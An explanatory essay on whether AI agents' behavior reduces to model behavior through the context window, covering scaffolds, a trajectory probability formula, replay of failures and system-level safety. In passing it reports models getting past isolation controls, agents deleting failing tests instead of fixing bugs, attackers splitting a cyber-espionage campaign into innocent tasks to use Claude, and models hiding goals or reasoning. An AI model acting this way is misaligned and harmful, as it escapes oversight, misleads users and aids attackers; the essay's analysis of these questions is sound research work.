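# The argument that AI agent scaffolds act only through the context window

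## Language models, context windows and scaffolds

An AI agent is a language model inside software that gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness. The most familiar agents are coding assistants that read a repository, edit files and run tests. As agents take over work that people used to do with chatbots, researchers have had to ask whether agents need a science of their own or can be understood as language models in a new setting. The reduction argument holds that agent behavior is nothing more than model behavior on some distribution of inputs, because a scaffold can affect a model only through the text that the model receives. Whether that is right depends on how models and scaffolds work.

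### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "unbelievable" might come apart into "un", "believ" and "able". The list of all possible tokens is the vocabulary, and developers settle it before training starts. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the model as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. One can write its output as

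$$p_\theta(x \mid c),$$

the probability that token $x$ comes next, given the context $c$. The context is the whole sequence of tokens that the model receives on one call. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

Each evaluation of the function gives a distribution for only one token. To produce a whole reply, the software that runs the model draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and evaluates the function again. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) explains to mechanical engineers that this repeats until the software draws a special stop token, and that the same context can produce different replies because each token is drawn at random.

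Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so everyone who uses that version calls the same function. Neither a long conversation nor a month of work on a codebase changes that function. If two calls to the same model produce different outputs, the cause is the context, the sampling settings (such as how strongly sampling favors likely tokens) or chance.

The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, call the model stateless, meaning that it loses anything the caller does not put back into the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers using Claude models send the full conversation history with every request by default, and may write the model's earlier replies themselves. The model has no record of its own to check those replies against.

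Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps a conversation on its servers for a few minutes, so that the developer sends only the new messages. The stored conversation still goes back into the context as text. Providers also cache computation from earlier calls, which saves work but adds no information. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, explains that a cache helps only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one.

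The context window is the upper limit on the size of the context. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives it as one million tokens for the company's current models, and the model's own output counts toward it. Accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens rises, an effect Anthropic calls context rot, so developers have reason to be selective about what they include even when the context is well below the limit.

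### What the scaffold does

The scaffold is the software around the model that builds its contexts, runs its tool calls, stores its memory and determines what happens next. The model, its scaffold and the environment it acts on (a code repository, a browser, a company's database) make up an agent system. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for the prompts and tool lists that exist before a run, and "harness" for the program that executes the run. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) mention this distinction in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* but drop it because the running program keeps rebuilding the prompts.

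Sources disagree more seriously about where the scaffold ends. Gertler and colleagues exclude the model's weights and the target environment. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, also excludes fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights, and activation steering, which alters signals inside the network while it runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a broader definition that lets a harness adapt the agent's behavior by reinforcement learning. If that includes changing the weights, the reduction argument fails, so the argument needs the narrower meaning. Even within that meaning, definitions differ. Liu defines a harness as a context-management system and holds that all its parts ultimately serve that purpose. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires a loop, a tool interface, context management and a form of control, such as a limit or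 an automatic check, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

Most parts of a scaffold are ways of putting text into the context. The system prompt is text that stays near the start of the context and describes the model's role and the rules it should follow. Tool definitions are also text. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows that the company's interface combines the developer's tool descriptions (a name, a purpose and a schema for the arguments) with the developer's system prompt into a single prompt. The model requests a tool in a set format, and software outside the context carries out the request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the code of a developer's own tool, only the description and the result.

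Retrieval adds outside material to the context window. A scaffold may search a document store before calling the model and insert the passages that match best, or it may give the model search tools and let it request what it needs. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as combining both approaches by loading an instruction file named CLAUDE.md at the start and fetching other files as needed.

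Memory files keep notes and rules on disk between sessions, and they affect the model only when their text enters a context. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code on nine tasks, each with a rule to follow. They put the rules first in a file with the name that the program looks for, and then in a file called AGENTS.md, which it does not load. The model followed three of the rules in all four runs with the first file but in none with AGENTS.md, because the text never entered its context. It followed two others in every run with either file, but a model also followed those two when it received no rules. Four runs per rule is a small sample.

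Long runs fill the context window, so scaffolds summarize the history, which engineers call compaction. Claude Code's scaffold asks the model to summarize the history, then starts a fresh context with that summary and the five files the agent opened most recently. Details get lost in this process. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a hypothetical first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which is still present after one round of summarizing but gone by the third.

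A scaffold can also hand part of the task to a sub-agent, which is a further series of model calls with a clean context. By Anthropic's figures, the sub-agent may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Only the summary enters the main agent's context. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) offers sub-agents through the same interface as file reading and web search. For the main model, delegation works like any other tool call, in which it sends a request and receives text.

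The loop typically continues as long as the model's output contains a tool call, and stops on a final answer, a refusal or a length limit. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues attribute the usual ending to the model, whose training and context make a closing message likely at a certain point. A developer can also cap the time or the number of steps, and a run that reaches the cap ends regardless of what the model would have produced next.

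### A coding task in three turns

The agent loop is the cycle in which the scaffold builds a context, the model answers, the scaffold acts on the answer and the result enters a later context. One pass through it is a turn. (OpenAI uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which may take hundreds of passes.) A small invented task shows the loop at work, with the contexts laid out in the way that Bolin describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The project contains a file, stats.py, with a faulty function:

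```
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The user types: "median([1, 2, 3, 4]) returns 3. It should return 2.5. Please fix it."

On the first turn, the context begins with a system message, the tool definitions (including a shell tool for running commands on the computer) and general instructions for coding work. It then has a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the project's rule file (here the single line "Run the tests after every change"), a note with the working directory and shell type, and finally the user's request. It does not yet contain the faulty code. The model outputs some brief reasoning and a tool call, `cat stats.py`, which prints the file. The scaffold recognizes the call, runs it without changing anything in the project, and captures the three lines of code. It then adds the reasoning, the call and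 the result to its list of messages.

The second context repeats the first word for word, with those additions at the end. (Codex holds the full reasoning in encrypted form for OpenAI's servers to decode, so the scaffold passes along some text that it cannot read.) The context now includes the code, and the model outputs a longer shell command that rewrites the function so that an even-length list gives the average of its two middle values, then runs the project's tests. The scaffold checks the command against the permissions, executes it and gets back "4 passed". This turn adds the command and its result to the message list, and it also changes stats.py itself. The context still contains the old version of the file, as the first turn printed it. The new version appears in the context only inside the command that wrote it.

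On the third turn, the model receives everything it received on the second, plus the edit command and the line "4 passed". It outputs a message telling the user that the function now averages the two middle values and that the tests pass. The output contains no tool call, so the scaffold stops. It displays the message and adds it to the list, so that a follow-up request would begin with the whole exchange in context. The corrected file remains on disk, and the model's weights have not changed.

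The three calls went to the same function, each with a longer context than the last. Because Codex resends everything, the total text it sends grows with the square of the conversation's length, as Bolin acknowledges. In a run this simple, the final list of messages is also the trajectory, the full record of what happened. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal coding agent from a Princeton and Stanford team, always works this way, with each step only appending to the list. Once a scaffold uses compaction or sub-agents, a single context may no longer hold the whole trajectory.

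### Deep learning science and its reach

Deep learning science studies how data, architecture (the layout of the network) and optimization (the procedure that adjusts its weights) shape what a network learns and how it generalizes to inputs outside its training data. Some researchers measure how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow. Others study why a network that could have fitted its training data in countless ways reaches one particular solution, or how a small set of examples late in training can alter behavior on subjects the examples don't cover. A typical experiment trains several networks that differ in one respect and compares their outputs on chosen inputs.

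Much safety research compares the behavior of models trained in different ways. A team might train two copies of a model, one of them on data that rewards flattery, and count how often each misleads a user. If the reduction argument holds, the result is also relevant to agents built on those models, and researchers still need to find out which contexts the agents produce and test the models on them. If the argument fails, the count may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when it runs for two days with a shell and a folder of its own notes. Research on how training shapes models would then become less useful as more AI use moves from chats to agents.

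A bad disposition can also do the most direct damage in an agent. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, in which its models got past isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, along with systems belonging to others. Without tools, the same weights could have produced only text. Some engineers already treat the surrounding software as decisive. Devarajan and colleagues write that the harness, not the model, determines whether an agent that is good at a task once will be good at it every time. A safety team that took this view would have to repeat its tests for each scaffold and whenever someone changed one.

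## The case that agent behavior reduces to model behavior

Researchers who build and train agents tend to assume the reduction argument without stating it, so readers have to infer it from their definitions. Its strongest form is as follows.

1. A language model with fixed weights and sampling settings gives every possible context a fixed probability distribution over outputs.
2. The model keeps nothing between calls, so an earlier event in a run can affect a later output only through the context of the later call.
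3. The scaffold leaves the weights, the sampling settings and the signals inside the network alone.
4. The rest of the agent system is ordinary software and the outside world, which respond to the model's outputs by rules of their own.
5. The science of models covers how models behave on any distribution of contexts, whatever produced those contexts.

The conclusion is that an agent's behavior is its model's behavior on the contexts the agent system produces, and that a science of models therefore already covers agents.

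Models are engineered as fixed functions without memory. The condition on weights and internal signals limits the argument to scaffolds in the narrow sense, but it is less strict than it looks. If a scaffold changes the sampling temperature halfway through a run, a defender can record the temperature next to each context and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. A scaffold can also be elaborate and still be ordinary software. It may run the tests after every edit and refuse dangerous commands, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote and that anyone with the source code can read. Anything nobody wrote down in advance must come from the model or from the world. Unlike the other claims, the claim about the science of models could never be established by reading code.

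Formal definitions of agents come close to the first half of the conclusion. *ReAct* (2022), an early design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, defines an agent by a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives the probability of each action $a_t$ in context $c_t$. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, list actions that include calling tools, editing a repository and messaging other agents, and say that a language model produces all of them in response to a contextual input. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Lightning*, call every generation a stateless mapping from prompt to response, and count any software that calls a model at least once as it runs as an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the harness as an automatic prompt engineer, which is very nearly the reduction argument's picture of a scaffold. These works define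 agents in order to train or survey them, and the reconstruction adds the further claim about which science covers agents.

### The probability of a run

The argument has a compact mathematical form. Let $s_t$ be the state of the scaffold and the environment just before call number $t$ to the model. The state includes the message list, the memory files, the code on disk, and anything else that could make a difference to what happens next. Each pass through the agent loop then has three steps:

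$$c_t = f(s_t), \qquad y_t \sim \mathrm{model}(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim g(\cdot \mid s_t, y_t).$$

The scaffold builds the context $c_t$ from the state, the model produces an output $y_t$, and the transition rule $g$ turns the old state and the output into the next state. A trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ calls has the probability

$$P(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{model}\big(y_t \mid f(s_t)\big)\; g\big(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, y_t\big).$$

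The start probability $P(s_0)$ covers the task and everything in place before the run. For the median task described earlier, $s_0$ contains the faulty stats.py, its tests, the project's rule file and the user's complaint.

The function $f$ stands for everything the scaffold does to build a context, such as choosing which messages to keep, looking up memories and adding tool descriptions. If any of these steps is random, one can include the random draw in the state so that $f$ stays deterministic.

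The term $\mathrm{model}(y \mid c)$ is the probability of the whole output $y$ given the context $c$. It is the product of each output token's probability given the context and the output tokens before it. On the first turn of the median task, this is the probability that the model asks to print stats.py rather than, for example, rewriting the function without reading it first.

The transition rule $g$ covers everything between one output and the next call. The scaffold parses the output, checks permissions and runs the command, and the environment responds. Printing a file has only one possible result, which $g$ gives probability 1, while a web search or a question to the user has many. The model's output is an input to $g$, and $f$ builds the next context from the state that $g$ produces, so the model influences its own later inputs.

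More complicated agents fit the same form. When a scaffold asks the model to summarize a long history, the summary is one more model output. A sub-agent's calls are further factors in the product, with the state recording which model is called next and with what input. In Hu and colleagues' account of memory, retrieving a note is part of $f$, while forming new memories and tidying old ones are part of $g$. Stephens and Salawu (2025), in *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies*, write an agent's run as a similar chain of probabilities. They note that the chain keeps its form whether the scaffold appends each result to the history, summarizes it or looks things up selectively. Their version counts the result of an action as part of the action, so it does not separate the model's part from the world's.

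One can write any random process as a chain of conditional probabilities, so the product form proves little by itself. The important part of the reduction argument is the middle factor, where the model's output depends on the state only through $f(s)$, and the function is the same on every turn and under every scaffold. If the scaffold builds the same context from two states, the model has the same chance of each output, even if the states differ in a thousand files. The model therefore enters the formula only as behavior on contexts.

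The closest published match is *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft engineers who train models inside existing scaffolds. It defines a hidden state that combines the harness's state and the environment's. The harness builds a prompt from its own part of that state, and the model draws a response based only on that prompt. The training program has no access to what happens between model calls, so it treats a run as a list of request-response pairs. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), from Stanford and New York University, has separate probabilities for the model's action given the visible context, the environment's next state, and the response that the harness shows the model. Multiplying them gives the trajectory formula for a scaffold that only appends. *HarnessBridge* (2026) describes the roles of $f$ and $g$ in words. The model works from the harness's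 representation of the run and can affect the environment only through actions that the harness dispatches.

The context in the formula has to mean the exact tokens. He et al. give the example of a model that produces the word "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving". The scaffold stores the word as text, and on the next call the tokenizer splits it into "hav" and "ing". The word looks the same in the log, but the model has received a different input, and the formula doesn't imply that it will behave the same way on both.

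### A memory note

In a hypothetical example of how the factors combine, an agent works in two sessions. At the end of the first session, the model writes a note recording which of two databases is safe to change. The scaffold saves the note and puts it in the context at the start of the second session, when the model has to make a change.

Suppose the model writes a correct note with probability 0.9. After a good note it acts correctly with probability 0.95, and after a bad note with probability 0.2, because it sometimes spots the mistake. The whole system succeeds with probability

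$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875.$$

An engineer now adds a check. The scaffold compares each note with a configuration file, and if the two disagree it throws the note away and calls the model again, once, on the same context as before. Suppose the check catches eight bad notes in nine and never rejects a good one. The share of good notes rises to $0.9 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{8}{9} \times 0.9 = 0.98$, and the system succeeds with probability

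$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.931 + 0.004 = 0.935.$$

| Note and action | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Good note, correct action | 85.5% | 93.1% |
| Good note, wrong action | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Bad note, correct action | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Bad note, wrong action | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| All successes | 87.5% | 93.5% |

The failure rate falls from 12.5% to 6.5%, although the model is the same function throughout. The check only changes how often the existing contexts occur, so that 2% of second sessions begin with a bad note instead of 10%. This changes the induced context distribution, the distribution of contexts that an agent system produces for its own model as it runs. The engineer could also have used the model $f$ to reduce bad notes, by putting the configuration file into the context where it writes the note. If the model writes a correct note 98% of the time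 on that longer context, the system reaches the same 93.5% success rate.

Improving how the model acts when it has a good note would help less. Even if the model never failed with a good note, the original system would succeed only 92% of the time.

### Three readings of "reduces"

The claim that agent behavior reduces to model behavior could mean that the system's parts determine its behavior, that the model explains that behavior, or that knowing the model is enough to predict it. A defender who has shown only the first can easily start treating the other two as shown.

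The formula implies that the start probability, the model, $f$ and $g$ together determine the probability of every trajectory. This rules out any additional property of the agent, such as a character or a goal, that could vary while the model, the scaffold and the environment stayed the same. But the model alone does not determine the result. With the model from the memory example, the success rate could be 87.5% or 93.5%, or much lower under a scaffold that lost the note.

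The formula does not show that the model explains the agent's behavior, because a product gives no special place to any one factor. A scaffold could send the model a chess position, discard the answer and play a move from a conventional chess program. The formula would still describe this system and include the model's outputs as factors, but the model would have no effect on how well the system plays. Although no one would build such an agent, the example shows that a model can appear at every step of the formula and explain none of the result.

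A defender can reasonably reply that in most real agents the scaffold is code that people can read, while the model is learned and opaque. When a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, we want to know why the model produced that command, and the permission rules that let it through don't explain that. For minimal scaffolds such as mini-SWE-agent, the interesting explanations do seem to me to be in the model, but this is less clear for larger ones. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) writes an agent's policy as a combination of the model's policy and a separate scaffold policy, which covers prompting, tool choice, memory and the order of work. The trajectory formula spreads that scaffold policy over $f$ and $g$. Both notations can describe the same system, but a separate symbol for the scaffold makes it easier to remember that the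 scaffold selects things too.

How much the model explains in a given case therefore has to be found by experiment. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that some scaffolds offer the model no tools while others offer 35, and that some keep the full history while others condense it. It points out that if two agents differ in both model and scaffold, comparing their trajectories cannot show which one caused a difference in behavior. A researcher has to vary one while holding the other fixed, and even then the share due to each may not be constant, because the value of the scaffold depends on the model inside it. For example, if a better model writes correct notes 99% of the time, the check that gained six points for the original model would gain less than one point for this one.

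Predicting an agent's behavior also requires knowledge of its scaffold. To get 87.5% in the memory example, a forecaster needs all three of the model's probabilities and must know that the scaffold carries the note from one session to the next. The probabilities are facts about the model, but only someone who knew what the scaffold does would think to measure them. A tester who tried the model only on well-written notes would forecast 95%. When a run has many calls, the easiest way to find out which contexts arise is usually to run the whole system, which means studying the agent.

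Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, dispute a version of the prediction claim that much safety testing relies on. This version, which they call scaffold-generalization, holds that a model's answers to short descriptions of situations carry over to what it does in real situations with a scaffold around it. In one of their examples, a model is told outright that a new version will replace its weights tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. An agent in that position might instead receive a workspace containing lunch plans, a fire safety policy, deployment files and a cheerful email about an upgrade. The model would have to infer the choice from these, and it would act by running commands instead of picking an answer.

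Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's paper is consistent with the formula, because the questionnaire and the workspace are two different contexts, and the formula allows the same model to behave quite differently on them. Someone who accepts the reduction argument could take the paper as advice to test models on the contexts that agents produce. The paper does challenge the habit of treating any convenient set of contexts as a stand-in for those. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also call their evidence preliminary and regard scaffold-generalization as an open empirical question.

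### Replaying a failure

A defender can still point out that the formula helps in investigating failures. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records. At some step the model produced the delete command in response to a particular context. If the logs hold that context, an investigator can run the same model on it again without the customer's database, the tools or the scaffold. The rerun gives the model everything it originally received, since the context was its only input.

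An investigator can then sample that one call a thousand times to estimate how often the model would issue the command, and remove one paragraph at a time from the context to see which of them the command depended on. With access to the weights, the investigator can also calculate the command's probability directly, examine the signals inside the network as it produces the command, and run the same context through earlier versions of the model to find out when in training the behavior appeared. These are the standard methods of deep learning science, and they apply to agents without adaptation.

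Tool calls are much harder to repeat than model calls. Devarajan and colleagues used Claude Code's scaffold with an OpenAI model to set up a tracing tool on a scientific computing job. The agent issued 39 shell commands, which the researchers found nobody could rerun as written. Seven contained the name of a folder created for that session, 13 read files from a temporary location, and others depended on what the shell had already loaded. Each model call behind those commands, by contrast, depended only on its context and the sampling settings.

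A useful replay needs good records. Luo and colleagues' system logs the input and output of every call, together with the model's version and settings such as the temperature. A single transcript saved at the end is often no substitute, because a run may not form one continuous sequence. When He and colleagues trained a coding agent, they joined consecutive calls wherever the second call's tokens exactly continued the first's. Only 36% of runs formed a single sequence, and the average run had 2.4. Summaries, sub-agents and changes in how the same text was tokenized split the others. Users of a commercial model can sample it again while the provider still offers that version, but they cannot inspect its internals or read the encrypted reasoning in a Codex log.

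Developers already use recorded contexts to change how agents behave. In *A Few Teacher Steps*, a small model attempts tasks, and a stronger model takes over at a random point in the recorded run and continues for a few turns. The small model then trains on those continuations. On a set of command-line coding tasks, this beat the best result from training on the stronger model's complete demonstrations, and the stronger model's work cost an estimated 83% less. Replaying a single model call requires only the context, but continuing a run also requires a saved copy of the environment for the stronger model's commands to act on.

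He and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the request-response pairs from its own runs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software bugs, rose from 41.8% to 56.4%. The pairs were enough to improve the agent without any record of what the scaffold did between them. However, the reward was based on the outcome of the whole run, so the training still relied on the complete system to determine which outputs were good.

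Replay can also show that the model was not at fault. If a tool returned last year's price list and the model quoted from it correctly, the recorded call will look sensible, and the investigator has to turn to $g$. Often the call that did the harm is a reasonable response to an earlier mistake. Du warns that one bad write to memory can pollute many later steps. In the memory example without the check, 64% of failures begin with a bad note. Someone who replayed only the final call in those cases would find the model acting on its note, as it does correctly in most other runs. The investigator needs to study the call at the end of the first session, where the model wrote the note. That call can be replayed too, but finding it requires the whole trajectory.

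## The case for studying the whole system

Replaying a call can show why a model produced an output, but the recorded context may not show whether the output did any harm. Suppose a model writes an email asking a colleague to open an attachment. The email is harmless if the attachment is a budget but an attack if it is malware, and the model's context may be the same in both cases.

### Harm that the model cannot recognize

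Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue from cases like this that most questions about AI safety have no answer at the level of the model alone. Whether an output does harm usually depends on who uses it and for what purpose. An adversary can keep those facts from the model, which then lacks the information it would need to make the right decision. (The two computer scientists call these facts "context" in the everyday sense, which is much wider than the tokens a model receives.)

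"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" reports small tests in which language models could write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person from public information. But the text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model never receives. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, including marketing emails.

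In the trajectory formula, let $s$ be the state in which an honest marketer asks for an email and $s'$ the state in which a criminal makes the same request word for word. Then $f(s) = f(s')$, so the model is equally likely to refuse both. If one such request in a thousand comes from a criminal, the model will refuse an average of 999 honest users for every criminal, and training it to refuse more or less often won't change that ratio. A scaffold could change the ratio by putting the attachment into the context, but a criminal who runs the model in his own scaffold has no reason to do that.

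Their biology example has the same form. They argue that instructions for making pathogens are already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, keeping cells alive in a lab and spreading the pathogen. Most questions about those steps concern synthetic biology in general, so guaranteeing that a model never helps a bioterrorist would require it to refuse all bioengineering questions. Unlike the phishing example, this one depends on how much a model adds to what people can look up, which may change as models improve.

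Even a perfectly truthful model could help someone spread disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false ones did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing himself.

They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also favor monitoring accounts. An analyst who reviews an account can consider hundreds of requests together, and sometimes the finished attack, while the model has to respond to each request as it comes.

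Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in the way it is scored). They accept that some outputs are bad no matter how they are used, such as sexual images of children and memorized copyrighted text. They also see a point in studying models to understand the harm from bad legal or medical advice, and they don't regard red teaming or alignment as useless.

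In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. He grants that they make several important points, but argues that finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach don't help.

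The two positions are compatible, despite their titles. O'Keefe is concerned with where an intervention is worth making, and Narayanan and Kapoor with where the facts that determine harm are found. For example, a model can't know whether the person in a requested nude image consented, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning it can't tell whether the image would be harmful. They still call it a worthwhile tradeoff for developers to make models refuse all such requests, because users lose much less when a model refuses to make nudes than when it refuses to write emails.

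The misuse argument is also weak when the model itself is the source of the harm. If a model sabotages its user's project without anyone asking it to, no adversary has hidden anything from it. Much research on training tries to measure this kind of behavior, and a tendency toward it looks like a property of the model.

Agents can make misuse easier or harder for a model to recognize. A single agent that carries out a whole phishing attack will at some point have the malicious page in its context. But a scaffold can also divide the work. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) cites Anthropic's report on a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers broke their operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security firm doing defensive testing. Each call could then be a reasonable response to its context while the system as a whole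 broke into computers. The essay infers that a system built from aligned models may not be aligned. It also offers the counterargument that whoever divides up the work needs a view of the whole, so a well-aligned model in that role should have some awareness of what it is doing. That awareness would not help if the attackers used a badly aligned model to divide the work, or divided it themselves.

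Little of this would surprise safety engineers in other industries. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that they assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, whereas researchers on frontier models typically look at general abilities, such as evading human control or explaining how to make bombs. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* calls safety a "whole system property" that inherently depends on circumstances. This is compatible with the reduction argument, which is a claim about behavior. Even a complete account of how the model responds to every context would not show which of its outputs hurt someone.

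### A program that calls a model

On a more radical view, the model is not the natural subject even when the question is about behavior. This view comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post *Scaffolded LLMs* uses its title to mean any systems that wrap a program around a large language model and chain together calls to it. These range from a script that adds "Let's think step by step" to a question, to a simulated town whose characters each run on a model.

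One reader objected that the name emphasizes the wrong thing. Programs make frequent system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data over a network. Nobody calls a word processor a scaffolded system call, or expects to understand it by studying system calls. In this reader's view, an agent is also an ordinary program. People can read and debug its code, which describes what the whole system does, and the program calls a model only for the reasoning steps it needs. The reader added that new inventions often turn out to be most useful as many small parts of a much larger machine.

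A footnote in *Scaffolded LLMs* gives an extreme example that supports this view. A language model can act as a NOR gate, a logic element that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 0. Since any digital circuit can be built from NOR gates, a scaffold with enough model calls could run a payroll or play chess. Every step would depend on the model, unlike in the earlier example where the scaffold discarded the model's chess moves. Yet the only relevant facts about the model would be its outputs for the four possible pairs of inputs. One would have to study how the scaffold connects the model calls to learn anything else about the system.

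Nobody builds agents like that, and the comparison with system calls is weaker for the agents people do build. A system call has a specification and almost always meets it, so programmers can ignore how it works. If opening a file went wrong one time in ten, depending on the file's wording, they would have to study it. The direction of control also differs, because a word processor's code determines which system calls it makes, while in the agent loop the model's output determines which tool the scaffold runs next. Someone could read all of mini-SWE-agent's source code and still not know whether it was about to correct a median function or delete the tests.

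The program view fits some systems much better than others, depending on how many decisions the code makes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three levels of model control in tests where agents process records while faults occur. At the lowest level, which is common in commercial products, the harness performs every critical step and the model fills in slots in a template. At the middle level, the harness fetches the pages of data and writes the final file, and the model decides only whether to retry or skip when a fault occurs. At the highest level, the model does everything, including writing the cleaned records and submitting them.

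Different models tied at the lowest level of scaffolding, where the program view is close to correct, and differed in reliability at the highest. But a low score at the highest level was hard to interpret for the weakest models, because they could have either made a bad decision about a fault or failed to copy out the records. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* concludes that a score can't be interpreted unless the level of scaffolding is reported with it.

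### Goals and beliefs in readable text

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a different reason to study agents as wholes. They argue that people can predict agents with folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

They define a language agent as a system that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps files of sentences, which play the roles of its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The scaffold gives each sentence its role by controlling when the model receives it and what happens to the model's answer. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town by Park and colleagues (2023), where the characters ran on GPT-3.5. Each character had a written backstory and a running record of its observations. The program used the model to score memories for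 importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for each day. One character, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading people to vote for him, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

Smallville illustrates how studying the whole agent can help predict its behavior. All the characters ran on the same model, so nobody could have told Sam from his neighbors by its weights alone, but someone who had read Sam's stated goal could have guessed roughly how he would spend the day. If this holds for agents in general, we can predict them better from their files than from their weights, and a science of agents would look more like psychology than like deep learning science. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model inside remains opaque. They compare it to human neurons, which are also hard to interpret, and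 we predict each other fairly well without understanding those.

"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" argues that a developer can state a language agent's goal in English instead of encoding it in a reward function, which removes the risk of rewarding the wrong thing, and that overseers can read the agent's plans and stop the dangerous ones. The paper gives two illustrative calculations, both starting from a 10% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control, given artificial general intelligence. Language agents lower that chance to 1.9% in one calculation and 0.05% in the other.

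The main objection is that people can read the text but can't tell from it what the model will do. Sometimes this gap is harmless. If a scaffold stored the opposite of every task and reversed it before use, anyone who knew the code could translate the file. But the model also interprets the text, by a process that nobody wrote down. *Scaffolded LLMs* cites work on glitch tokens, odd strings that made some GPT-3 models behave erratically, and research suggesting that harmful text in the training data can leave associations that ordinary-looking phrases trigger. It also gives a speculative example in which a prompt full of references to Renaissance Italy makes an agent behave like a Machiavellian. A more ordinary problem is that the same sentence can fit several courses of action. "Make the tests pass" could lead an agent to fix the bug or to delete the tests, and which is more likely depends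 on the model.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a version of this objection in which an advanced model develops its own goals and writes plans that secretly serve them. They reply that the model doesn't know it is part of an agent, has no information about the scaffold, and can carry a plan from one call to the next only by writing it in the agent's memory, where people could find it. This reasonably described Smallville, but it doesn't describe a current coding agent, whose context opens with a system prompt and a list of tools, and whose model may have been trained on thousands of runs inside a scaffold. Training on the outcome of runs also brings back the reward functions that language agents were supposed to avoid. People can't always read the agent's memory either, since Codex's message list, for example, contains encrypted reasoning.

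Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), in which a hint in the prompt influenced the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 but never appeared in their written reasoning. An agent's written plan might likewise hide its real causes. They answer that agents would not receive biased prompts, and that they themselves could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first answer is optimistic, because an agent's context is full of text that nobody has checked for hints, such as a user's guess about what caused a bug.

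Folk psychology remains a usable method of prediction despite this objection. It works well enough on people, even though their stated reasons are often incomplete. But the objection shows that its success with agents depends on models usually acting on a sentence the way a human reader would expect. A defender of the reduction argument would say that establishing this, and finding the exceptions, is a job for the science of models.

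### The pair of model and scaffold

Researchers who run agent benchmarks have taken an intermediate position, mostly for practical reasons. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) proposes the "harness-model pair" as the unit of evaluation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, describes scores from a single scaffold as "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) makes a similar point about a public leaderboard for coding agents. A model and a scaffold together produce each entry, but the leaderboard shows neither separately.

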